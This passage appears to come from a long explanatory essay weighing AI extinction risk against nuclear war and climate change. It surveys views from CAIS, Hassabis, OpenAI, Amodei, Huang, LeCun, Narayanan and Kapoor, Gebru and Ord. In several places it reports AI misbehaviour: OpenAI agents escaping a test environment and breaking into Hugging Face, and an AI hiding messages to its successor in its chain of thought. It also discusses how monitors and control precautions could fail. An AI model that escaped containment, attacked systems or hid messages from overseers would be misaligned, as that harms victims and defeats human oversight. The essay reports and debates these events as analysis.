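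The sentence also refers to the risk of extinction from AI, but calls pandemics and nuclear war only "societal-scale risks". Someone who believes, as Tallinn does, that nuclear war would leave survivors can therefore sign it without contradiction. CAIS blurred this distinction in the headline of its press release, which put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". That sounds like a claim about the size of the two risks, which was not in the statement people signed.

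Hendrycks explained the nuclear comparison in more detail than the statement does. He likened the signatories to nuclear scientists of the 1930s, who urged caution before anyone had built a bomb, and stressed that nobody was accusing ChatGPT of endangering humanity yet. The precedent is less encouraging than he made it sound, because when Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939 that a nuclear bomb might be possible, his letter helped to start the American programme to build one.

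In the press release, Hendrycks also said that the world had "successfully cooperated" to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that AI needed the same level of effort. The number of warheads has fallen since the 1980s, which supports his point about cooperation, but the decline began about 40 years after Hiroshima. People who expect AI to improve quickly do not think humanity will have that long to learn to live with it.

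### Why the statement leaves out climate change

Climate change is the obvious omission from the statement's list, especially since climate scientists signed it. No explanation from the organisers has surfaced. CAIS gave none in its press release or on the statement's page, and Hendrycks didn't address the omission in his published remarks to the New York Times and the Associated Press. The words "such as" leave the list open, so the statement doesn't imply that climate change matters less.

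Readers of *Statement on AI Extinction*, an EA Forum post announcing the statement, guessed at why it left out climate change. One thought the omission was tactically correct, because many people who would sign a comparison with nuclear war would refuse to put AI on a par with climate change. Another feared that a climate comparison would draw attacks from both sides of American politics, because the left would think the signatories didn't care enough about warming and the right would think AI risk was as fake as they considered climate change.

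A third reader gave a reason unrelated to tactics, arguing that AI resembles nuclear weapons and engineered diseases more than it resembles global warming because far fewer actors are involved and the disaster could be abrupt. This is the best of the three reasons, though it fits a sudden takeover better than the gradual delegation that Tallinn describes, which looks more like the build-up of carbon dioxide.

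The reader who first raised the omission thought that climate change is the one major risk the world is handling well, while it badly underfunds work on pandemics and nuclear war. If so, asking for AI to be a priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war is a modest request. McKibben signed for nearly the opposite reason, because he thinks the world ignored the climate warnings. They can both be right, since climate change gets far more attention now than it did in 1989, but that attention came late.

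Someone else in the discussion suggested the ozone layer as a comparison, and was told that this would make AI look trivially easy to fix, because governments had saved the ozone layer by regulating a couple of hundred factories that already had a substitute. An analogy suggests how hard a problem is, and usually who should solve it.

### Hassabis and the slow response to climate change

Hassabis made the climate comparison that CAIS had left out. In October 2023 he urged the world to treat AI's dangers "as seriously as other major global challenges", citing climate change as an example, according to The Guardian's *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*. He explained that, with climate change, "it took the international community too long to coordinate an effective global response", and "we can't afford the same delay with AI."

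Hassabis was therefore using climate change as an example of failure. He did not say which threat was more likely or would kill more people, and he was not predicting disaster. He told The Guardian Weekly (*Hope or horror?*, 2023) that he took "a middle way". He was "not in the pessimistic camp", since otherwise he wouldn't be working on AI, but he also disagreed with those who see nothing to worry about.

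Drawing on the comparison, he proposed starting with "something like the IPCC", which The Guardian quotes him describing as "a scientific and research agreement with reports", and building up from there. Governments founded the IPCC in 1988 to assess published climate research, which it summarises in long reports every few years. It does no research of its own. Governments approve the reports' summaries line by line, which makes the findings hard for them to disown later, but the panel cannot order any country to cut its emissions.

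Hassabis did not address in those remarks the fact that the slow response he complained of happened while the IPCC was publishing its reports. If the world had a respected scientific panel for 35 years and still acted too late, the lack of such a panel can't have been the main problem. His proposal makes more sense as a first step, which is how he presented it. The recurring International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, is now close to that step. Its writers, like the IPCC's, describe the evidence but can't make anyone act on it.

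By February 2025 Hassabis was less hopeful about the later steps. Around the time of an AI summit in Paris, he said international rules seemed "very difficult for the world to do", according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). "Just look at climate. There seems to be less cooperation. That doesn't bode well." Climate change, which he had cited in 2023 as a mistake to avoid, was now his reason to expect the same mistake again. The United States and Britain had just refused to sign the summit's communiqué, even though critics had already complained that it contained no enforceable commitments.

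### OpenAI and the nuclear inspectors

Eight days before the CAIS statement, Altman and his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that within ten years AI systems might exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They argued that because the risk could be existential, people could not simply react to accidents, and they gave nuclear energy and synthetic biology as earlier examples of technologies with this property.

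They proposed "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the UN's nuclear watchdog, set up in 1957, as International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA* explains. It promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and sends inspectors to civilian sites to check that nobody has diverted uranium or plutonium to make weapons. When a country cheats, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council. It doesn't disarm the countries that already have nuclear weapons.

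The proposed AI agency would cover any project above a set level of capability or computing power. It could require audits, inspect systems, test whether they meet safety standards, and limit how widely developers deploy them. OpenAI suggested that tracking computing power and energy use, much as inspectors track uranium, would make this feasible. Companies could start by adopting parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could follow. Smaller companies and open-source projects below the threshold would be exempt. The agency would deal only with existential risk and leave each country to decide other questions, such as what an AI system may say.

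This body would be stronger than the IAEA, its model, in one respect, because it could limit the deployment of AI systems by companies in every member state. The IAEA has no such power over reactors, since each country's own regulator decides whether one may be switched on. Governments might be much slower to grant an international body that power over AI. It is also unclear whether inspectors could find what they were looking for.

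The comparison to nuclear energy rather than nuclear weapons also matters, because people who compare a technology to a weapon tend to want to ban it or keep it from spreading. The IAEA exists so that countries can keep using nuclear technology under inspection, and OpenAI openly wanted to keep building AI. Altman and his colleagues expected AI to bring a much better world, and they thought stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime" and might fail even then.

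Under a less famous proposal in the same post, leading developers could agree to limit how much the capabilities of the best AI systems grow each year, with the new agency backing the agreement. The proposal draws little on either the climate panel or the nuclear inspectors, and three years later it became the centre of the debate.

### Amodei's nuclear comparisons in 2026

Amodei has referred to nuclear weapons to make several points. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he asked readers to imagine 50 million people suddenly forming a country around 2027, each more capable than any Nobel laureate and able to think and act ten times as fast as everyone else. He wrote that a competent security official would probably call this "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century, possibly ever".

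The past century includes the whole history of nuclear weapons, so the official in this story ranks AI above them. But the ranking applies only to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that nobody had built, and Amodei said nothing in the essay was meant to convey certainty or even likelihood. He rejected the view that AI will inevitably try to seize power, and thought humanity's odds were good if people acted decisively and carefully. His view of the severity was close to Musk's, but he was much more guarded about the probability.

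Amodei returned to nuclear weapons to draw a contrast. Like Gates, he worried about small groups, and he quoted a 25-year-old warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy that the dangerous technologies of the new century would not need the rare materials of a nuclear programme. Amodei argued that this matters because the ability to kill on a large scale and the wish to do so rarely go together. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose, but an AI system could supply the skill to a disturbed loner who has the motive.

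His examples partly support his argument. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, but it was unable to produce contagious weapons. That suggests a lack of skill limited the death toll. It doesn't establish that an AI system could talk a beginner through the laboratory work, which both his argument and Gates's depend on.

The essay's third nuclear comparison concerns trade. According to Futurism's *In Excelsis AI*, Amodei compared American sales of advanced AI chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" and then boasting that Boeing had made the casings. Here he was treating AI as a source of power that a rival should not have, and was no longer discussing the danger of losing control of it.

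In June, Amodei chose a milder comparison in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that the best analogy for AI, "at least at the current stage", was to cars, aeroplanes or drugs, which modern economies need but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He therefore wanted a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, the American agency that certifies aircraft before they carry passengers and can ground them afterwards. Independent testers would examine the most powerful AI models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed.

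Anthropic published a detailed version of the proposed rules alongside the essay. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would apply only to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to report serious security incidents within 15 days.

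Amodei expected the analogy to stop applying. The most powerful systems might soon look "more like weaponizable nuclear materials", he wrote, which would make them a threat to humanity and not merely to public safety. He thought tougher measures might then be necessary, but did not want to write them before the danger was clearer. This is the most careful of the leaders' comparisons, because he says what would have to change before AI belonged in the nuclear category. Its weakness is that waiting until the danger is clearer could leave too little time to act. Altman and his colleagues had wanted to start building an international authority in advance because negotiating one takes years, and Amodei himself complained that AI can be transformed in the time Congress takes to pass a law.

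Later in the same essay he wrote that AI would reshape world politics "like nuclear weapons, but potentially even more so". He was again talking about military and economic power, and he wanted a coalition of democracies that would share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. The nuclear comparison can therefore support two different policies. Rivals have a reason to accept joint inspections if AI could destroy everyone, but each country has a reason to build it first if it makes its owner dominant. Amodei believes both, and he admits that the two aims conflict.

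### The call to slow down

By September Amodei had concluded that testing and regulation would not be enough by themselves, and he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons, neither of which compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change. The first was that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer, partly because it was helping to build its own successors, and the second was the attack on Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he warned that within six to 12 months more capable agents could hijack large networks of computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be severe economic harm, but far less serious than the deaths a nuclear war would cause.

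Amodei's plan has three stages. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they could check whether it keeps its safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The second stage revives the speed limit that OpenAI had suggested in 2023, and Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. The last stage would involve seeking cooperation from China, which Amodei still wanted to hold back by denying it advanced chips.

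Alberto's newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* compares the dispute between worried developers and President Trump, who rejected a slowdown, to the one between J. Robert Oppenheimer and President Truman after the first atomic bombs. It also reports that Hassabis and Musk supported Amodei, and that the response from China was to call the plan a "Cold War playbook".

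On 23 September, Altman and Amodei urged world leaders at the UN Security Council to work together on governing AI and warned that the technology could outpace humanity's ability to control it, according to Compton and Lachter (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*. That summary of their appeal contains no comparison with nuclear weapons or climate change, though either man may have made one in the chamber. The setting itself suggested a comparison with nuclear weapons, because the council's five permanent members are the five countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers.

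In November, Amodei (2026) objected in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to people who picture building AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a set probability of disaster. He argued that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test their systems and on whether they are willing, or required, to hold a dangerous one back. His point was about AI, but it applies equally to nuclear war and climate change. The chance of nuclear war depends on what governments do in a crisis, and future warming depends on how much carbon people burn. AI belongs beside them in this respect, and all three differ from a supervolcano, whose eruption doesn't depend on human decisions.

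## Leaders and researchers who reject the comparison

People who reject the comparison between AI and nuclear war often do so for conflicting reasons. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks AI will not destroy humanity and that frightening people about it does harm. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, thinks AI is already hurting people and that talk of extinction lets the companies responsible avoid accountability. They also disagree about whether governments should intervene, which Gebru supports and Huang opposes.

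### Jensen Huang and the cost of fear

Huang told CBS News in September 2026 that there was a "0% chance" that the world would end in 2030. According to Financial Express, he also called it irresponsible to scare people. His remarks followed posts attributed to Jacob Coxon that said AI developers believe the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

Taken literally, Huang's claim ruled out only one date, so someone who expects superintelligence in 2040 could agree with him and still consider AI a greater risk than nuclear war. His estimate of zero was also very confident, given that he had told the podcaster Joe Rogan that nobody really knows how AI will affect people's lives or world politics, as TechSpot reports.

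Jensen Huang has a better argument about what fear does to people who believe the warnings. He told Axios (2026) in July that scaring workers and companies away from AI was the greater danger. His usual example is radiology, where reading scans is one part of caring for patients. If students hear that AI reads scans better than people do and conclude that radiologists won't be needed, hospitals will run short of them. *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'* (Ma, 2026) reports that he blames fellow chief executives for this sort of harm. Huang has also argued that pessimism deters the investment that would make AI safer, according to Slashdot's *Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* (2026).

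These harms are real, but they don't affect whether the warnings are true. A wrong forecast about radiologists is weak evidence about the risk of engineered diseases. Huang doesn't object to every warning. "Warning is good, scaring is less good," he said in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia’s Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026).

Huang made his fullest objection to the nuclear comparison in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who was questioning him about selling chips to China. Patel brought up Amodei's remark about selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Huang called the comparison "lunacy". Patel then likened chips to enriched uranium, which has both peaceful and military uses. Huang called that "a lousy analogy", and later added that China can make its own chips. Patel also made a weaker claim, that advanced computing power "is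 not a nuclear weapon, but it enables a weapon of a kind", because the models that run on it can find unknown security flaws in software. Huang answered that the same logic would rule out memory chips or even electricity. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons* reports that he called the comparison "stupid" in a talk at Stanford.

The point about electricity is a good one, because modern armies can hardly do anything without it, yet nobody treats a power station as a bomb. Patel replied that the United States already restricts exports of the technology for making the most advanced memory chips, so the consequence Huang presented as absurd is already partly US policy. Huang's position is also closer to the CAIS statement than the word "lunacy" suggests. He had already agreed that it would be bad if Chinese companies were the first to get a model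 that finds such flaws, and had said countries should talk to make sure that nobody uses AI in that way.

Huang also dismisses the idea of an all-powerful "god AI". He said that if people want to take things to that extreme, "we should just stop everything" (Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth*). He seems to have meant this to show that the idea is silly, but someone who takes superintelligence seriously could agree that everything should stop.

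The events of 2026 have weakened one part of Jensen Huang's case. He told Axios that governments should not restrict AI because of scenarios that have not materialised, but one of them did materialise, on a small scale, in the attack on Hugging Face. In September he was still attributing the talk about cybersecurity to companies with products to launch, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, took the opposite view, calling the concern about such incidents responsible and not "over-alarmist". Nothing in 2026 came close to killing everyone, however, so the year's events barely affect Huang's dismissal of extinction by 2030.

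### Machines without motives

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, disagrees with them about how intelligence relates to the drive to dominate. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), a *Scientific American* article written with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, he argued that this drive comes from evolution, which favoured it in social animals that compete for mates and status. In his view, developers need not build it into a machine, so an AI system could be much smarter than its owner without wanting to take over.

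Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests heavily in technology companies, argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. Because AI isn't alive, he wrote, imagining that it will want to kill anyone is a category error, like expecting a toaster to come to life.

Both arguments work well against Musk's demon, but less well against Bostrom's calculating device, which could kill its owner without hatred or ambition, or against Altman's point that survival helps with most goals. LeCun replies that engineers can give machines objectives with limits built in, but engineers don't always get the objective they intended, as the agent that ignored the coin showed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company. The attack shows that such systems can do serious harm without the motives that LeCun and Andreessen say they lack,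 though it doesn't show that they will seek power.

LeCun has also long argued that large language models, which learn by predicting text, are the wrong route to human-level AI because they lack lasting memory, a grasp of the physical world and a real ability to plan. He thinks people will get there by another route. In 2023 he compared regulating superhuman AI to regulating transatlantic jet travel in 1925. His point was that jets became safe because engineers worked on actual engines, and nobody could have written useful rules before jet engines existed.

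The obvious reply is that aircraft became safer because investigators found the causes of crashes and engineers improved the next design. If the first serious failure of a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to investigate. LeCun is still right that it is hard to make something safe before anyone knows how it works. The progress that shocked Gates and the attack on Hugging Face are both evidence against the idea that language models can't plan well enough to be dangerous, but neither settles whether such models can become superintelligent, which is what LeCun mainly denies.

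Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning team and later led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, joked in 2015 that he didn't worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe there. Russell's comparison is stronger. Companies are spending enormous sums to build the advanced AI that Ng considered remote, so whether anyone will be ready for it matters more than how far away it is.

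After the CAIS statement appeared in 2023, Ng named pandemics, climate change and asteroids as dangers to large parts of humanity. He said AI would be a key part of the solution and concluded that people should develop it faster. Tallinn similarly thinks AI can fix other dangerous technologies, but he also thinks people might get AI wrong. Ng's argument remains fairly strong in 2026, because delaying AI harms anyone it would have cured. Gates, who consults AI programs in his work on malaria, accepts the benefits but told GeekWire that the negatives will "substantially outweigh the positives" if people fail to manage them.

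Andreessen also asked believers in AI doom what observation would prove them wrong. This is a fair question, but they can only partly answer it. Researchers can check predictions that AI systems will deceive testers or break out of restrictions, but they can't safely test whether a superintelligence would kill everyone.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take AI much more seriously than Andreessen does. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, classes AI with electricity and the internet as a "normal" technology. They accept that AI may transform society and that its capabilities will probably keep growing, but they expect the transformation to take decades, which would give people and institutions time to adapt.

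Their main reason is that inventing something is much faster than putting it to use. Electric generators barely raised productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Safety concerns slow adoption further. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals, and experiences like that make hospitals cautious.

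The most direct reply is *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* by the AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years. It argues that the least careful users determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but in one study 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. The group also thinks the only users who matter for its scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and can start using a new model the day they finish it.

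Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take over AI research gradually, with no single moment when recursive self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no jump, but adds that the face of Mount Everest is continuous too, and "you still wouldn't want to ski down it". Amodei says AI was already speeding up work on its successors in the summer of 2026. If he is right, adoption is no longer slow in the AI industry, where speed matters most to people who fear superintelligence. His account doesn't contradict slow adoption in other industries, or the claim that most people will feel the effects of AI over decades.

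In an interview, Yascha Mounk's magazine Persuasion (2026) put a simpler objection to Narayanan, that something on the scale of electricity still feels pretty abnormal. He answered that AI is a technology everyone should take seriously. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* points out that gradual effects would not show AI to be continuous with earlier technologies. Both objections have some force, but they are mostly about the word "normal", and the comparison with nuclear weapons depends on whether people can keep control of AI.

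### Control without a superintelligence in a box

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to talk about power, the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. Humans became powerful through tools, with hardly any change to their brains. People who fear loss of control imagine that AI systems will first become capable enough to gain great power and then use it against human interests. Those who expect superintelligence mostly despair of preventing the first step, so they try to align the systems to use their power well. Narayanan and Kapoor have little faith in alignment and would concentrate on keeping AI systems from gaining that power.

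This means control depends on many ordinary precautions. No single one has to be perfect, and nobody has to work out how to contain a mind that can outwit everyone. An organisation can audit a system before using it and monitor it afterwards. It can limit the system's access to what a task requires, make its actions reversible, and install cut-offs that stop it automatically when something goes wrong. Engineers already protect power plants and computer networks in these ways.

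Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to weed out dangerous systems early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. A system that pretended to behave well until it gained power would be harder to catch, but they call deception an engineering problem and point out that developers can look inside their own systems.

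All this depends on AI systems not becoming much more capable than people who have AI to help them. Narayanan and Kapoor offer two tests of this view. They predict that AI will not beat trained humans by a meaningful margin at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters more for control, because a system that could persuade the people overseeing it to give in would make most other precautions worthless. They discount some experiments in which AI persuades people to give small sums to charity, since people often do that willingly.

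The Hugging Face incident poses a problem for this account. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend precautions like the closed test environment, which failed. They also want society to rely chiefly on defences at the target, but Hugging Face's defences failed too. However, the testers had deliberately removed safeguards, and people did regain control, so the incident is evidence that individual layers can fail, not that all of them will.

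OpenAI also found evidence that AI had altered its own chain of thought, the notes a system writes as it reasons, to leave messages for a future version of itself. Suleyman said nobody knew why. This weakens the assurance that developers can look inside their systems, although OpenAI did find the messages by looking.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that regulation can stop competition from making companies careless, as it did with meatpackers, steamboat operators and mine owners. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo has outlasted more reckless rivals such as Cruise. They admit that social media went worse, and that bankruptcy is little comfort if a company grows so big that its failure "might take down civilization with it", which is the case that worries Coxon.

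Narayanan and Kapoor think the right comparison is with nuclear power. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not unsafe reactors, because a country that has a reactor accident suffers most of the damage itself. The analogy fits accidents with AI in ordinary use, but it leaves out the worst cases. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis and agree that nuclear weapons may be the right comparison there.

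They also distinguish the two threats by the kind of uncertainty involved. When astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, either it was on course or it wasn't, and more observations settled the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor call such a risk speculative, because its true size may be zero. They put catastrophic misalignment in this class. Nuclear war is different, because it depends on events that nobody can foresee, and no amount of research will show the risk to be zero. (They reject attempts to put a probability on AI catastrophe partly for this reason.)

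This distinction is useful and is a good reason to fund research on misalignment, but it is a poor reason to rank misalignment last. Until astronomers knew whether YR4 would hit, a 2% chance of an impact was as good a reason to prepare as any other 2% chance. Astronomers could also observe YR4 from a safe distance, whereas people may have to build a superintelligence to learn whether it is dangerous.

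### A second argument against treating AI like a bomb

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asked whether AI is normal. He accepted that AI's effect on jobs was slow but thought the dangers of cyberattacks and engineered diseases justified extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*.

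They conceded that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to retrain a workforce or redesign a factory before doing harm. Their case against treating AI as a weapon therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from it.

They argue that keeping nuclear weapons from spreading took a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and that this worked as well as it did because a bomb needs enriched uranium, whereas AI has no such bottleneck. They expect determined rivals, especially states, to match the best models within months, so a ban would delay rivals only briefly and governments would have to tighten it constantly. They favor resilience instead, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. This includes screening orders for synthetic DNA more effectively and helping schools,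 hospitals and power grids find their own security flaws. Programs that find flaws faster than any human have been freely available for years, and defenders have made good use of them.

Someone who ranks AI above nuclear weapons could accept nearly all of this. If nuclear weapons are controllable because they need uranium, and AI has no equivalent, then AI is harder to contain, which is one reason people give for fearing it more. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that defenders can prepare for a cyberattack in ways they can't for a warhead. That is convincing for software, which a company can patch overnight, but less so for a new disease. They say an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can block access to these, though Gates thinks AI is already removing some of the barriers.

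Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that governments will do what they recommend, and on this point they and the people they criticise now disagree less. In slides for a talk on the original essay, Narayanan summed up preparedness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track" (Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*). But the 2026 essay calls governments' record on resilience underwhelming and warns that, unless they invest heavily, they may be forced into the extraordinary measures it opposes.

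### Harms that already have victims

Narayanan and Kapoor write that, if AI is a normal technology, then inequality, mass surveillance and the concentration of power matter far more than the catastrophic risks. Gebru and her allies had made a similar argument for years, with more anger and less confidence that institutions will adapt. The two positions support different policies. A review in Jotwell, which covers legal scholarship, points out that the normal-technology argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

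Gebru lost her job at Google in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper she had written with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and others. The paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), described a language model as a system that strings words together by probability without any reference to meaning. Bender has since argued that people find superintelligence plausible partly because they mistake fluent text for evidence of a mind. She therefore disagrees with LeCun's aim of building machines with human-level intelligence, an idea she considers misleading.

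The Future of Life Institute proposed the six-month pause, which Hinton called unrealistic, in an open letter published in March 2023. Gebru, Bender and their two co-authors replied that the letter focused on imaginary minds and ignored the exploited workers who label data, the taking of writers' and artists' work, the flood of synthetic text and images, and the growing power of a few companies. They wanted regulation aimed at the companies. They argued that warnings that "AI" might do something terrible make it harder to see that companies decide what to build.

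Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal and a former Google employee, objected to ranking the risks at all. In May 2023 Hinton told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Whittaker found it stunning that anyone would say that harms to women, Black people, disabled people and workers in insecure jobs were not existential. A wrongful arrest or a denied benefit can be existential for the person it happens to. She also thinks that today's AI grew out of the surveillance business and depends on data and computing power that very few companies have, and that the danger therefore lies in who controls it.

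In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which helps technology firms attract investment and resist regulation. It said doomsday talk also lets a small and similar group of executives and engineers dominate the debate, while the people AI already affects go unheard. The editorial was more concerned about a catastrophic conflict, and said the military AI race already under way raised that risk.

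Hinton would reply that a present harm can still be smaller than one that might come later. Few people would have told the nuclear scientists of 1939 to consider only the harms of existing weapons. Most measures against present harms also don't compete with measures against future ones. A law that makes companies test their systems and report accidents would help against both bias and loss of control. Experiments could test whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Whittaker's objection to the word "existential" is harder to answer, because it is about whose suffering counts. Defining the word as the permanent ruin of humanity makes it clearer but doesn't settle how to weigh that ruin against injustice today.

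The break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 made it harder to separate present harms from future ones. It had an identifiable victim, and it also involved the autonomous behaviour that Gebru and Bender had treated as fantasy, which counts against their claim that such fears are imaginary. But their point about responsibility now looks stronger, because headlines about rogue agents make it easy to forget that people at OpenAI chose to build the agents, removed safeguards and ran the test.

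### Accepting the danger, disputing the remedy or the ranking

Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, used to think fears of AI were overblown. The title of an article he wrote in 2016 (listed in AI2's *Oren Etzioni*) says that asking whether AI is evil "distracts us from the real concerns". His reply to Gates's essay of August 2026 (Etzioni, in *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription*) is much more sympathetic to people who worry about AI, at least about its effect on work. He cites a Stanford finding that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment among their peers in less exposed work. The same researchers see no economy-wide displacement.

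Etzioni rejects most of Gates's remedies. He says a tax on tokens, the units of text that AI companies bill for, would be like taxing keystrokes. A class of students learning calculus with an AI tutor might pay more than a company that had used AI to replace 40 people. He is also sceptical about new institutions. Gates says his proposed international body will take years to build and that the world must act quickly. Etzioni agrees with both points and concludes that governments should use the regulators they have. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration can already rule on AI that diagnoses patients, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue fraud.

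This is sensible for mortgages and medical devices, and governments could act on it at once. But neither agency could do much about a foreign group that uses AI to design a disease, or about agents that have escaped their developer's control. Gates told GeekWire that he had expected such loss of control to be many years away, but that it was already happening. In his reply, Etzioni discusses jobs but not those dangers, and he does not say where AI ranks beside nuclear war. He makes a good argument against some of Gates's policies but does not rebut Gates's ranking.

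Climate researchers have a stronger objection to ranking climate change below AI. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues, several of them climate scientists, argued that warming above 3°C is understudied relative to its likelihood, and that warming could lead to catastrophe indirectly, through famine, conflict and disease, and leave societies less able to survive another shock. If so, people who rank climate change lower because it probably can't kill everyone directly are relying on too little research and overlooking the indirect risks.

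Supporters of the ranking can fairly reply that AI has indirect effects too, and that decades of climate science have made the worst climate outcomes at least somewhat easier to estimate. But neither threat has a well-studied worst case, so the reply is not a reason to rank AI higher. The AI incidents of 2026 have no bearing on Kemp's argument, because they aren't evidence of how hot the planet will get or how societies will cope.

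The Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the Manhattan Project founded in 1945, rejects ranking AI as a separate risk, arguing that AI changes risks that already exist. The July attack fits this view well, since breaking into companies' computers is an old crime that AI made faster and larger. A superintelligence that pursued its own goals would not fit, because it would be a new danger. But much of what people could do about AI now, such as screening DNA orders, repairing hospital computer systems and keeping people in charge of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, would also address older dangers.

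## What the probability estimates show

Altman's ranking and Huang's dismissal of the danger both depend on how likely an AI catastrophe is, but neither man gave probabilities for both AI and nuclear war. Several researchers have, but Ord's estimates are the only well-known ones that cover AI, nuclear war and climate change on one scale.

### Ord's estimates

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 10 for AI, and at about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. His estimate for AI is about a hundred times as high as his estimate for either of the others. According to AlterNet, the climate change figure reflects the possibility that warming will be much more severe than many people expect.

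Ord studied the research on each threat and gave his best guess, rather than calculating these numbers from a model. He asked readers to treat the guesses as showing the right order of magnitude, not as precise or fully objective. He has explained the 10% figure for AI as the product of two guesses, an about 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century and an about 20% chance that, if they did, they would lose control of their future.

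Separating Ord's two guesses makes it easier to see where people disagree. Someone who considers superintelligence certain this century, but keeps Ord's guess about how likely engineers are to fail to control it, gets a risk of 20%. Someone who keeps his guess about whether it will arrive, but thinks engineers would fail to control it only one time in 500, gets 0.1%, which is no higher than Ord's figure for nuclear war. Whether AI ranks above nuclear war therefore depends mostly on the chance that engineers fail to control it, for which there is much less evidence than for whether it will arrive.

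Ord's figure for nuclear war is low mostly because he thinks humanity would probably survive and recover. The gap between AI and nuclear war also depends on his definition of existential catastrophe, which includes an unrecoverable dystopia. AI could probably produce one more easily than a nuclear war could, so he does not necessarily think AI is a hundred times as likely to kill everyone.

### The forecasting tournament

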